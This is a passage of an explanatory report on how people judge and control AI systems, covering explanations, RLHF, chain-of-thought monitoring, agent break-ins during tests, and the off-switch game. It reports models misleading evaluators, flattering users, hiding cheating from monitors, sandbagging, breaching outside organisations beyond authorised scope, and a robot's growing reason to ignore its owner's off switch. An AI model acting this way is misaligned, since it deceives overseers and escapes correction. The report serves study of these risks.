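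Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect such mistakes to be common when AI systems do safety research, even if the systems aren't trying to sabotage it. If developers train a system to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some may also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the system under test that it is being tested.

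People could also draw the wrong conclusion from research in which every paper is sound. Suppose ten papers suggest that a new system is safe, and each had a one in five chance of doing so even if the system were dangerous. If these chances were independent, a dangerous system would get ten reassuring papers only about once in ten million times (0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001). But if all ten relied on the same assumption, and could only go wrong if it was mistaken, a dangerous system would get ten reassuring papers one time in five. AI-written papers may share more such assumptions than human ones, because the same model may have written them all. Bowkis and colleagues think debate and similar methods cannot yet handle this, because these methods don't combine related pieces of evidence properly.

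### Small trials and reversible use

When people can't check all the consequences beforehand, they usually start on a small scale. A new drug typically goes to a few dozen volunteers, then to a few hundred patients and then to thousands, and doctors keep reporting side effects after it goes on sale. Software companies often give an update to a small share of users first, watch for faults and restore the old version if necessary.

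A small trial can still do unnecessary harm if people don't wait to see the first results before continuing. In March 2006, researchers in London gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men. The dose was about 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals. They treated the men about ten minutes apart, and the first serious symptoms appeared only after all six had received the drug. All six suffered organ failure but survived. If the researchers had waited a day after treating the first man, they would probably have harmed only him. An official inquiry recommended longer gaps between participants when such drugs are first tested in humans.

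Some harms are too rare to find in a trial. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000. Doctors can then discover it only by monitoring the much larger number of people who take the drug later.

These methods work only if the harm appears while few people are using the product, and if people can then undo it or at least stop it from getting worse. CFCs met neither condition. No trial in a thousand kitchens, however long, would have revealed the damage, because it came from the accumulated leaks of a whole industry. Once scientists discovered the damage, nobody could collect the gas that had leaked. The most common CFC refrigerant stays in the atmosphere for about a century, and scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover until around 2066.

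People can meet both conditions for many things an AI system might propose. A hospital could try a new staff schedule on one ward for a month and keep the old schedule ready. But people can learn little from a small trial about problems that depend on scale. One town could test a new way of running its power supply without learning what would happen if a thousand connected towns did the same. In other cases the trial itself might be irreversible. Biologists could keep a plastic-digesting bacterium in sealed tanks for years, but they probably could not get it back if they released it into the sea.

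Safety research on very capable AI systems may be the hardest case. Carlsmith notes that developers can try again if a mistake spoils an attempt to make a system more capable, but they might not be able to after a mistake in the argument for releasing a dangerous system. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a response to his essay on LessWrong, adds that developers can ultimately judge capabilities work by objective measures such as revenue, but for alignment they have only human judgement, which may be faulty.

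Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try", when failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Christiano agrees that there will be such a try, but expects people to learn a great deal beforehand from experiments on weaker systems, including experiments that deliberately reproduce the failures they fear. He also expects developers to keep training systems as their abilities gradually increase, so safety methods will never have to handle a large, sudden gain. Yudkowsky expects sudden gains, and thinks some of the worst problems will first appear in systems that are already powerful enough to be dangerous. If he is right, a safety method could succeed in every earlier trial and still fail when first used on a dangerous system.

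## Whether explanations help people judge what they rely on

When people can't test a system's advice before acting on it, they can still ask for an explanation. Suppose an AI system recommends a drug and, when a doctor asks why, replies that the patient has a bacterial infection and healthy kidneys. If the doctor has seen a blood test that shows kidney damage, the explanation lets her catch a mistake. If she didn't know that the drug can harm damaged kidneys, she learns something she can use with other patients. But she may gain only a feeling that the recommendation makes sense, which can be just as strong when the recommendation is wrong.

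### Why people overrate their understanding

In experiments published in 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the effect they studied, describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated their understanding of 48 items. They then wrote explanations of how four of the items work, showing how each step causes the next. Next, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again on the same scale.

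People rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People overrated themselves more on mechanisms than on film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. People notice at once when they can't name the capital of Mongolia, but they may use zippers all their lives without having to explain what the slider does to the teeth.

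Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, give the usual account that adults recognise the illusion when they try to explain the thing they thought they understood. But Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found in three studies that explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. Trying to explain something may therefore make people more modest in general without helping them identify exactly what they have failed to understand.

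People may also confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker. She only wants instructions, but once the music starts she may feel that she has also learned how radio waves make it work.

The participants in these experiments lost some confidence when they explained something themselves, but AI users mostly receive explanations. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people who watch explanations in online videos are particularly prone to overestimate how much they understand. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could make this worse, because people may mistake what they can easily look up for what they know, or a shallow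 explanation for a deep one. The doctor could guard against this by trying to justify the prescription in her own words before she looks at the system's reasons again. That would show her some of what she doesn't understand, though not whether the drug is right.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Some explanations do teach people something new. The best evidence that people can learn from a system far better than they are comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. It never saw a human game, but in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its neural network had patterns corresponding to many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked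 for concepts humans did not have and tried to teach them to some of the best players in the world.

When AlphaZero considers a position, its network turns the board into thousands of numbers, and the program searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones from the same search. If AlphaZero preferred a continuation because of some idea, a pattern in the numbers should be stronger along that continuation than along the others. The researchers therefore looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, that satisfied

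v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ stands for the network's numbers at step t of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ for its numbers at the same step of a worse one. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Each list of weights was a candidate concept, with no name or description attached.

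Most candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. They counted the concept as teachable if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

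To test for novelty, the researchers compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both tests.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each received puzzles on three or four of these concepts. They first tried to solve the puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

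| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn near the king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. With that pawn out of place, White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and two of four afterwards. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a less successful case, in which a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a practice puzzle but not in a later puzzle on the same concept.

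Overall, the grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, got worse on two and stayed the same on three. If each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to improve or worsen, eight or more would have improved about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but call the study only a proof of concept. No comparison group studied other games by AlphaZero, so the grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves, although players at that level look for such moves anyway.

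The study is therefore some evidence that experts can learn ideas from a superhuman system by studying examples, without a verbal explanation. It provides little evidence about how many such ideas people could learn, or whether ordinary players could learn them. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who learned to repeat one of its mistakes would also have scored well. Someone who studied KataGo's games in the same way might have learned to ignore the ring of stones that defeated it.

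### Whether explanations expose wrong answers

Most users want to know whether the answer in front of them is right. An explanation helps with that only if it makes them more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. In several experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from AI systems about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in an experiment with 308 people who used a language model to answer factual questions. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied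 sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

An explanation can raise someone's score without making her better at catching mistakes. Suppose a system gives 80 right answers out of 100, and a user accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. She also rejects the other 10 wrong answers, so she judges 70 cases correctly. If explanations make her more trusting, she might accept 72 of the right answers and 13 of the wrong ones. She would then judge 79 cases correctly, even though she accepts three more wrong answers than before. Researchers who measured only her overall score would count the explanations as a success.

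This matters for interpreting large summaries of the research, which mostly measure performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone. The doctor who overruled a more accurate system whenever they disagreed would lose accuracy in the same way.

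Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

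That last result seems to favour explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. It also doesn't show whether people caught more mistakes or just accepted more answers, like the user in the example. Another reason for caution is that AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the results. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, but they call this a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

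An explanation is most likely to expose a mistake when checking it takes much less effort than solving the problem. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). People relied less on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. If a system draws its route through a maze, the route is a certificate, like Cole's two factors, because the user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. If a system instead highlights the words that led it to call a review positive, the user still has to read the review and judge it herself.

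### Training on human approval

Some explanations are convincing because developers have trained the system to convince people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. Wrong answers that look right to the raters also get high ratings.

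*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this training affected the people who evaluated the answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They judged outputs from the same model before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two rewards, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general ratings of chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

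| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' performance on the tasks, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't being lazy.

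When answering questions, the trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed in full. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier version's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

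Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. One detection method could almost perfectly identify flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on these models' programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. The models were small by today's standards and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems, though people who use AI at work are often in a hurry too.

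A similar problem appeared in a widely used product in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the reward that had limited flattery. A small trial before the release had suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

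### Training systems to be easy to check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weaker checker can assess. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Then they retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

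In Wen's experiment, the reward model kept its weaknesses throughout training, so the trained model could keep exploiting them. In prover-verifier training, the sneaky prover exposes the verifier's weaknesses, and the next round corrects some of them. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that a more careful verifier will accept. As training went on, people with limited time also checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though the verifier used in training was a small model, not a person.

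People became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's solutions. A user who receives a clear, well-organised solution therefore still needs a reason to think it comes from the helpful prover. The method also requires developers to know which solutions are correct during training, which is possible for school mathematics but not for a plan to improve a school. For such plans, they would have to hope that training on problems with known answers also makes the model's other answers easier to check.

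Training a model to write legible solutions also makes it less accurate. A model trained only to get the right answer solves more problems, but people find its solutions harder to check. Whether legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on what the user would do with an answer she couldn't check. If she would discard it, she loses nothing by using the more legible model. Developers might avoid some of the loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for people. But the rewritten argument could then differ from the one that produced the answer, just as ChatGPT's Lean proofs departed from the written proofs it was translating.

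### Whether stated reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Someone who wants to know whether the answer is right can check the steps of this reasoning as an argument, even if the model didn't actually reach the answer that way. But someone who wants to know whether the model is biased, or is trying to cheat on a test, needs the reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually influenced the answer.

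In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a certain option was correct. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In the rest, a reader would have seen reasons for the answer without learning about the hint.

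Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read another's reasoning while it worked on programming tasks. The monitoring model caught more cheating than when it saw only the actions and outputs, because the reasoning often stated the plan to cheat. But when the researchers penalised the other model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it. In mid-2025, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

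OpenAI has since found that the reasoning of its newest released model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's technical report, which describes "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), Astra can control what appears in its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

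These results come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide what it was doing, so they show what it can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. OpenAI thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because a model has to write down more of its plan when the task is complicated. If later models can do more without writing anything down, the risk will extend to harder tasks.

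OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if some of those flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, a model that revealed less of its reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI says developers need ways to audit models beyond examining the chain of thought.

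## The difference between benefiting from a system and controlling it

An audit that finds a fault in an AI system helps only if someone can then correct or stop the system. That ability is control, and people can have it or lack it whether or not the system benefits them. Someone benefits from a system if her life goes better with it than it would have without it, even if she doesn't know the system exists.

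A driver normally benefits from her car and controls it. A patient under general anaesthesia benefits from a drug whose mechanism nobody can fully explain, but she can't ask the surgeon to stop. She consented beforehand, an anaesthetist watches over her, and within hours she can make her own decisions again. A well-kept cat also benefits from arrangements it doesn't control. It eats regularly, sees a vet and probably lives longer than a stray, but it will never have a say in whether its owner moves house or gives it away.

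A machine can also harm the people who control it, because control protects them only from harms they know about or suspect. From the 1920s to the 1950s, many shoe shops had X-ray machines that showed customers the bones of their feet inside new shoes. Shop assistants could switch the machine off whenever they liked, but they used it many times a day because they didn't know what the radiation could do to them.

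People who use AI systems today are in a position closer to the patient's than to the driver's. They have some control, since they can reject an answer or cancel a subscription, but only the developer can change the system itself.

### Control without comprehension

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes a circuit and turns on the heating. The thermostat works without any theory of heat, and the person who turns the dial doesn't need one to choose the temperature.

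People also direct animals that they cannot explain. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) suggests that doctors and soldiers should at first treat opaque, autonomous AI systems somewhat as handlers treat dogs. A handler does not know how her dog recognises the smell of explosives, but she has learned what it does well, what distracts it and when to call it back, and she is responsible for what it does. Wood accepts that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that an AI system may change with every update, while a handler keeps working with the same dog.

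If comprehension isn't essential, control must require something else. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist Ross Ashby identified one requirement, the law of requisite variety. Suppose 12 different disturbances can affect a system, and a regulator has three possible responses. In Ashby's basic case, if the regulator always gave the same response, each disturbance would lead to a different outcome. Each response can therefore produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so three responses can produce it for at most three. The 12 disturbances must then lead to at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes. To produce the same outcome every time, the regulator would need at least 12 responses.

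With r disturbances and c responses, the minimum is r/c. Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In the example, using base-2 logarithms, this is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, which again means four outcomes. No invention can get round the law, because it is a fact about how a table can be filled in. But the law gives only a minimum, since even twelve responses are no use to a regulator that cannot tell which disturbance has occurred, or whose responses are all bad.

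The minimum is lower when several disturbances lead to the same outcome without help. If each response turns up to two disturbances into the same outcome, the minimum in the example falls to 12/(2 × 3) = 2. A house with thick walls stays at much the same temperature through many kinds of weather, so its heating needs to adjust less. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web page on cybernetics, gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons in quite complex surroundings just by increasing or decreasing its random movements.

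An off switch is the extreme case of this, because pressing it stops the machine whatever the machine was about to do. Someone who can only let a machine run or stop it can prevent a huge number of different accidents. But she loses the machine's benefits whenever she stops it, and she would need many more responses to make it do something better.

She can also get those responses by delegating. Ashby pointed out that if a perfect regulator takes its target from a controller, the controller has complete control over the outcome. A householder sets the dial to 20 degrees, and the thermostat adjusts the heating as the weather changes. In the same way, someone could use an AI system to control a power grid far too complicated for her to manage herself. This works only if the system takes its target from her, as a thermostat does because it has no other target it could pursue.

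### What the good regulator theorem proves

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves a much weaker result than its title states, though it seemed to prove that regulation requires a kind of comprehension. If the title were literally true, nobody could control an AI system without having a model of it.

In their theorem, the state of a system, S, and the action of a regulator, R, together determine an outcome, Z. The best regulator is the one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measured unpredictability by entropy:

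H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Suppose half of all days are cold and half are warm. A room is comfortable if its heater is on when it is cold or off when it is warm. It is freezing if the heater is off on a cold day, and stifling if the heater is on on a warm day. A heater that switches on at random makes the room comfortable half the time, freezing a quarter of the time and stifling a quarter of the time, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. A heater that is on every cold day and off every warm day keeps the room comfortable all the time, which reduces the entropy to zero.

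The first step of the proof is to show that, in each state of the system, all the actions the best regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. If they led to different outcomes, using the action that leads to the more common outcome more often would lower the entropy, so the regulator would not have been the best. The second step is to replace those actions with a single one, which doesn't change the outcome. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one fixed action for each state, or R = h(S). Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model.

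They admitted that some of the best regulators are not models even in this sense. If two heater settings were equally comfortable on cold days, a regulator that chose between them at random would do just as well, though it would be more complicated than necessary.

The word "model" is also so broad here that the rule "on when cold, off when warm" qualifies. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth notes that a regulator that merely copied the system's state would qualify too, and that the proof assumes the regulator can see that state perfectly. A steady outcome also need not be a good one, since a heater that kept the room at a constant 60 degrees would produce an outcome with zero entropy. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), Thobani concludes that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need an internal model, because its definition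 covers systems that don't use one.

Later versions repair some of this. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) allows chance to affect the outcome. Wentworth's version gives conditions under which a regulator must store a real model. The regulator must make the best possible decisions, receive some information early and some later, and remember as little as possible in between. The later information must also be able to present it with a wide enough range of decisions. Suppose a doctor going off duty leaves a note for a colleague who may face almost any question about a patient overnight. The shortest note that still allows the best answer to every question must record exactly how likely each possible condition is. Wentworth proves that what such a regulator remembers must be equivalent to those probabilities.

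In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) drop most of these requirements but claim less. They call something a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it keeps conditions within acceptable limits indefinitely, like a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove that an observer can always describe such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently as new information arrives. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they are partly the observer's choice, so another observer could attribute different ones to the same thermostat.

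None of these theorems shows that people must comprehend an AI system to control it. A supervisor who only has to press a button when a red light comes on needs hardly any model of the system, but Wentworth's result suggests that one who may have to correct it in unforeseen ways needs a much better model.

### Machines too fast to interrupt

A supervisor with a stop button still has to press it in time. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned about this at the end of the 1950s. By then, checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people might eventually be able to understand everything a machine did, but he worried that they might do so only long after the machine had finished.

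Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he no longer gets feedback from them about where his limbs are. The patient falls over even though he has the strength to stand. In the same way, people may be able to turn a machine off but lack the information they need to know that they should. This can happen even if the machine is slow in absolute terms. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

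Wiener concluded that if people can't interrupt a machine in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Learning machines make this harder because their designers no longer follow many of the steps the machines take to reach a decision. Wiener was particularly worried about using war games to train machines for nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differed from what a country really wanted, the machine might win on points while destroying the country.

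On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had the problem Wiener described. Faulty software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its engineers could change the software at any time, but they didn't know which part was at fault, and one of their corrections made the problem worse.

Wood and Rebera use high-speed trading as an example of why putting a human "in the loop" does not guarantee control, since nobody is quick enough to step in. But people can set limits in advance, when they have time to deliberate. American stock exchanges, for example, now halt trading automatically when prices fall by a certain percentage. Such limits work only for dangers that people have foreseen and can measure, so Wiener's advice still applies to other dangers.

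Incidents in 2026 showed that useful AI systems can exceed their instructions, and that their developers may find out late. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* dates the earliest test to April.

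In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent contacted an outside chatbot without permission. By September 25, the company had said it would pause the rest of the training and testing of its most capable models. Three days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope people had authorised.

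The July break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability, so they are weak evidence about what an ordinary assistant would do with someone's email. They also don't show intent to harm anyone, since METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. The developers could still stop the systems once they knew what had happened, but OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents, and Anthropic told the public about its first incident months after it happened. Shelving the new model was a safer kind of control, because the company acted before millions of people could use it. This kind of control depends on the problem appearing in tests, which it might not if a model can recognise that it is being tested.

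### Keeping control or relying on good aims

People disagree about what could make the benefits of very capable AI last. Some think people can count on those benefits only while they keep control. Others think a system's own good aims could be enough. Still others think people will be treated well only as long as important institutions need them.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is the best-known advocate of keeping humans in control of AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he notes that gorillas now survive only if humans let them, and asks how humans can avoid depending on more intelligent machines in the same way. He doesn't think people can fully specify the right purpose for a machine, as Wiener's advice seems to require, so he proposes that developers build machines that pursue what people want while remaining uncertain what that is. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch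 it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it is wrong about what they want.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) states this argument mathematically. Suppose a robot gives its plan a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing her 10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets her decide and she always judges correctly, she will stop the bad plan, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she is wrong one time in ten, it is still 5.

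But suppose the robot becomes 95% sure that the plan is good. Going ahead without her is now worth 9 points, while letting her decide, with the same rate of mistakes, is worth only 8.5. A robot that cared only about the expected result would ignore her. She would gain half a point on average if its confidence were justified, but if it had misunderstood what she wanted, she would be unable to switch it off. A system would presumably become surer of itself as it improved, so this reason to accept human control could weaken.

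Controlling AI systems also raises a moral problem if they have interests of their own. Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners wanted them to be both clever and obedient, and argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), worries that his work could help people treat AI systems in ways that later generations would find horrifying. He still thinks it is better for people to know how to prevent AI systems from seizing power, but considers how much control they should then use a separate question.

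The alternative is to build a system whose aims are so good that people would be happy for it to act without their permission. Carlsmith calls this "complete alignment", in which a system fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection. Some writers think complete alignment is necessary. They expect a superintelligent system, one far better than any expert at almost every mental task, to pursue its long-term goals very forcefully and resist correction. If those goals were even slightly wrong, they think, the system would create a future with almost nothing of value.

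People who relied on a system in this way would be in the position of the cat. They might do very well, but they would have to judge the system's character before handing over power, and could do nothing if they were wrong. Wood, following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, separates performance trust, the belief that something is capable and reliable, from moral trust, the belief that it is sincere and ethical. A good record of translating documents supports performance trust. Complete alignment would also require a great deal of moral trust, and the tests people have for sincerity and ethics are the ones a system could most easily learn to pass.

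Carlsmith doesn't think people need complete alignment to get most of the benefits of superintelligence. He separates the goal of gaining those benefits from the goal of avoiding a "loss of control", in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, until humans are sidelined or dead. A society that avoided loss of control but gave up the benefits would lose a great deal, but in his terms it would not have failed. OpenAI made a small choice of this kind when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

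He describes several ways to achieve both goals. People might get much of the benefit from narrower systems, or from many fast systems that are only slightly better than humans, and never build superintelligent agents. They might build such agents but use them only for limited work such as mathematics. Or they might learn to get the agents' full help safely, which is what he means by solving the alignment problem. To do this, he thinks people could combine limits on what a system can do, motives that include firm rules such as not lying, and the ability to shut it down. If one of these failed, the others might still work.

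Carlsmith's standard is deliberately modest. It doesn't require people to be able to make ever more capable systems safe, stay safe forever, or keep up with reckless competitors. He admits that one careful developer could meet it and everyone could still lose control soon afterwards because of somebody else's system. He hopes that people would by then have help from safe, very capable AI with these further problems.

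"Access" is also a modest term, meaning only that somebody could use the systems to cure cancer, even if nobody does. A dictator who used them only to strengthen his rule would still have access, and he might control them perfectly. For everyone else, who controls the systems matters at least as much as whether any human does.

### How benefit wears control away

People can also lose control of a system that always obeys them, because it works so well that they come to depend on it. Satellite navigation, for example, was so accurate that the US Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars, although it resumed in 2015. In 2010 the United States switched off Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio stations that ships and aircraft could have used instead. Governments can still choose to stop using the satellites, but the cost now makes that impractical. *The economic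 impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (London Economics, 2023) estimated that losing satellite signals for a week would cost Britain about £7.6 billion.

Some evidence suggests that skills can lapse within months. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen, and in most randomised trials this has helped doctors find more adenomas. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who were used to this help performed without it.

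Researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI at the end of 2021. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex.

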